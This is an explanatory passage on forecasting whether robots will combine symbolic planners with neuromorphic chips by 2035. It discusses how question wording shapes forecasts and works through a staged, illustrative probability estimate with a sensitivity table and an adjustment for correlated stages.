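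The answer to a forecasting question can depend on its exact terms. Manifold's question about 10,000 humanoids counts only robots that can lift a 5-kilogram box off the floor and carry it 10 metres. Many of the humanoids shipped in 2026 were small entertainment models that might fail this test.

Neuromorphic chips have attracted much less interest. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which of the following companies will announce a new neuromorphic chip* (2022) asked about announcements by 30 June 2023. A new chip or a new system built from existing chips counted, but a new application didn't. Its 66 forecasters gave Intel a 19% chance, and Intel did announce a system, Kapoho Point, built from Loihi 2 chips. Events with a 19% chance should happen about one time in five, so one miss doesn't discredit the forecasters. We also can't infer anything about robots from the result, because a company can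 announce a system that no robot maker buys.

### A staged forecast for the combination

No forecasting question covers a robot that combines symbolic planning with a neuromorphic chip, but anyone can build a forecast in stages. Take the event to be that, by the end of 2035, a company sells and customers use a robot whose symbolic planner chooses its actions and whose neuromorphic chip handles some of its sensing. Each stage gets a probability that assumes the earlier stages have happened, and the overall probability is the product:

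*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. The last column gives the overall result if that stage alone becomes ten percentage points more likely.

| Stage, by the end of 2035 | Illustrative probability | Result with 10 points more |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies sell robots that do varied chores | 80% | 9.5% |
| 2. At least one such robot uses a symbolic planner | 60% | 9.8% |
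| 3. At least one of those also contains a neuromorphic chip | 25% | 11.8% |
| 4. It passes safety checks and customers keep using it | 70% | 9.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 8.4%. The third stage matters most because it is the least likely. Making it certain would raise the overall probability to 33.6%, while making the second stage certain would raise it only to 14%. The low figure reflects the earlier finding that ordinary chips already do most of a robot's computing well enough.

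Multiplying the stages' average probabilities gives too low a forecast, because the stages tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI greatly speeds up research. The first three stages might have probabilities of 95%, 75% and 35% with fast research, and 65%, 45% and 15% without it, while the fourth stays at 70% either way. These average out to the figures in the table, which multiply to 8.4%. But the product is 17.5% in the fast case and 3.1% in the slow one, for an average of 10.3%.

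The definition of the event affects the forecast even more than the arithmetic does. If the planner itself had to run on spiking neurons, the forecast would need a fifth stage. Giving that stage an illustrative probability of 5% would cut the original 8.4% to about 0.4%. The looser definition is easier to meet, because a robot maker could buy fingertips with a neuromorphic chip already inside, as it buys cameras and motors, and leave its planner on an ordinary processor.
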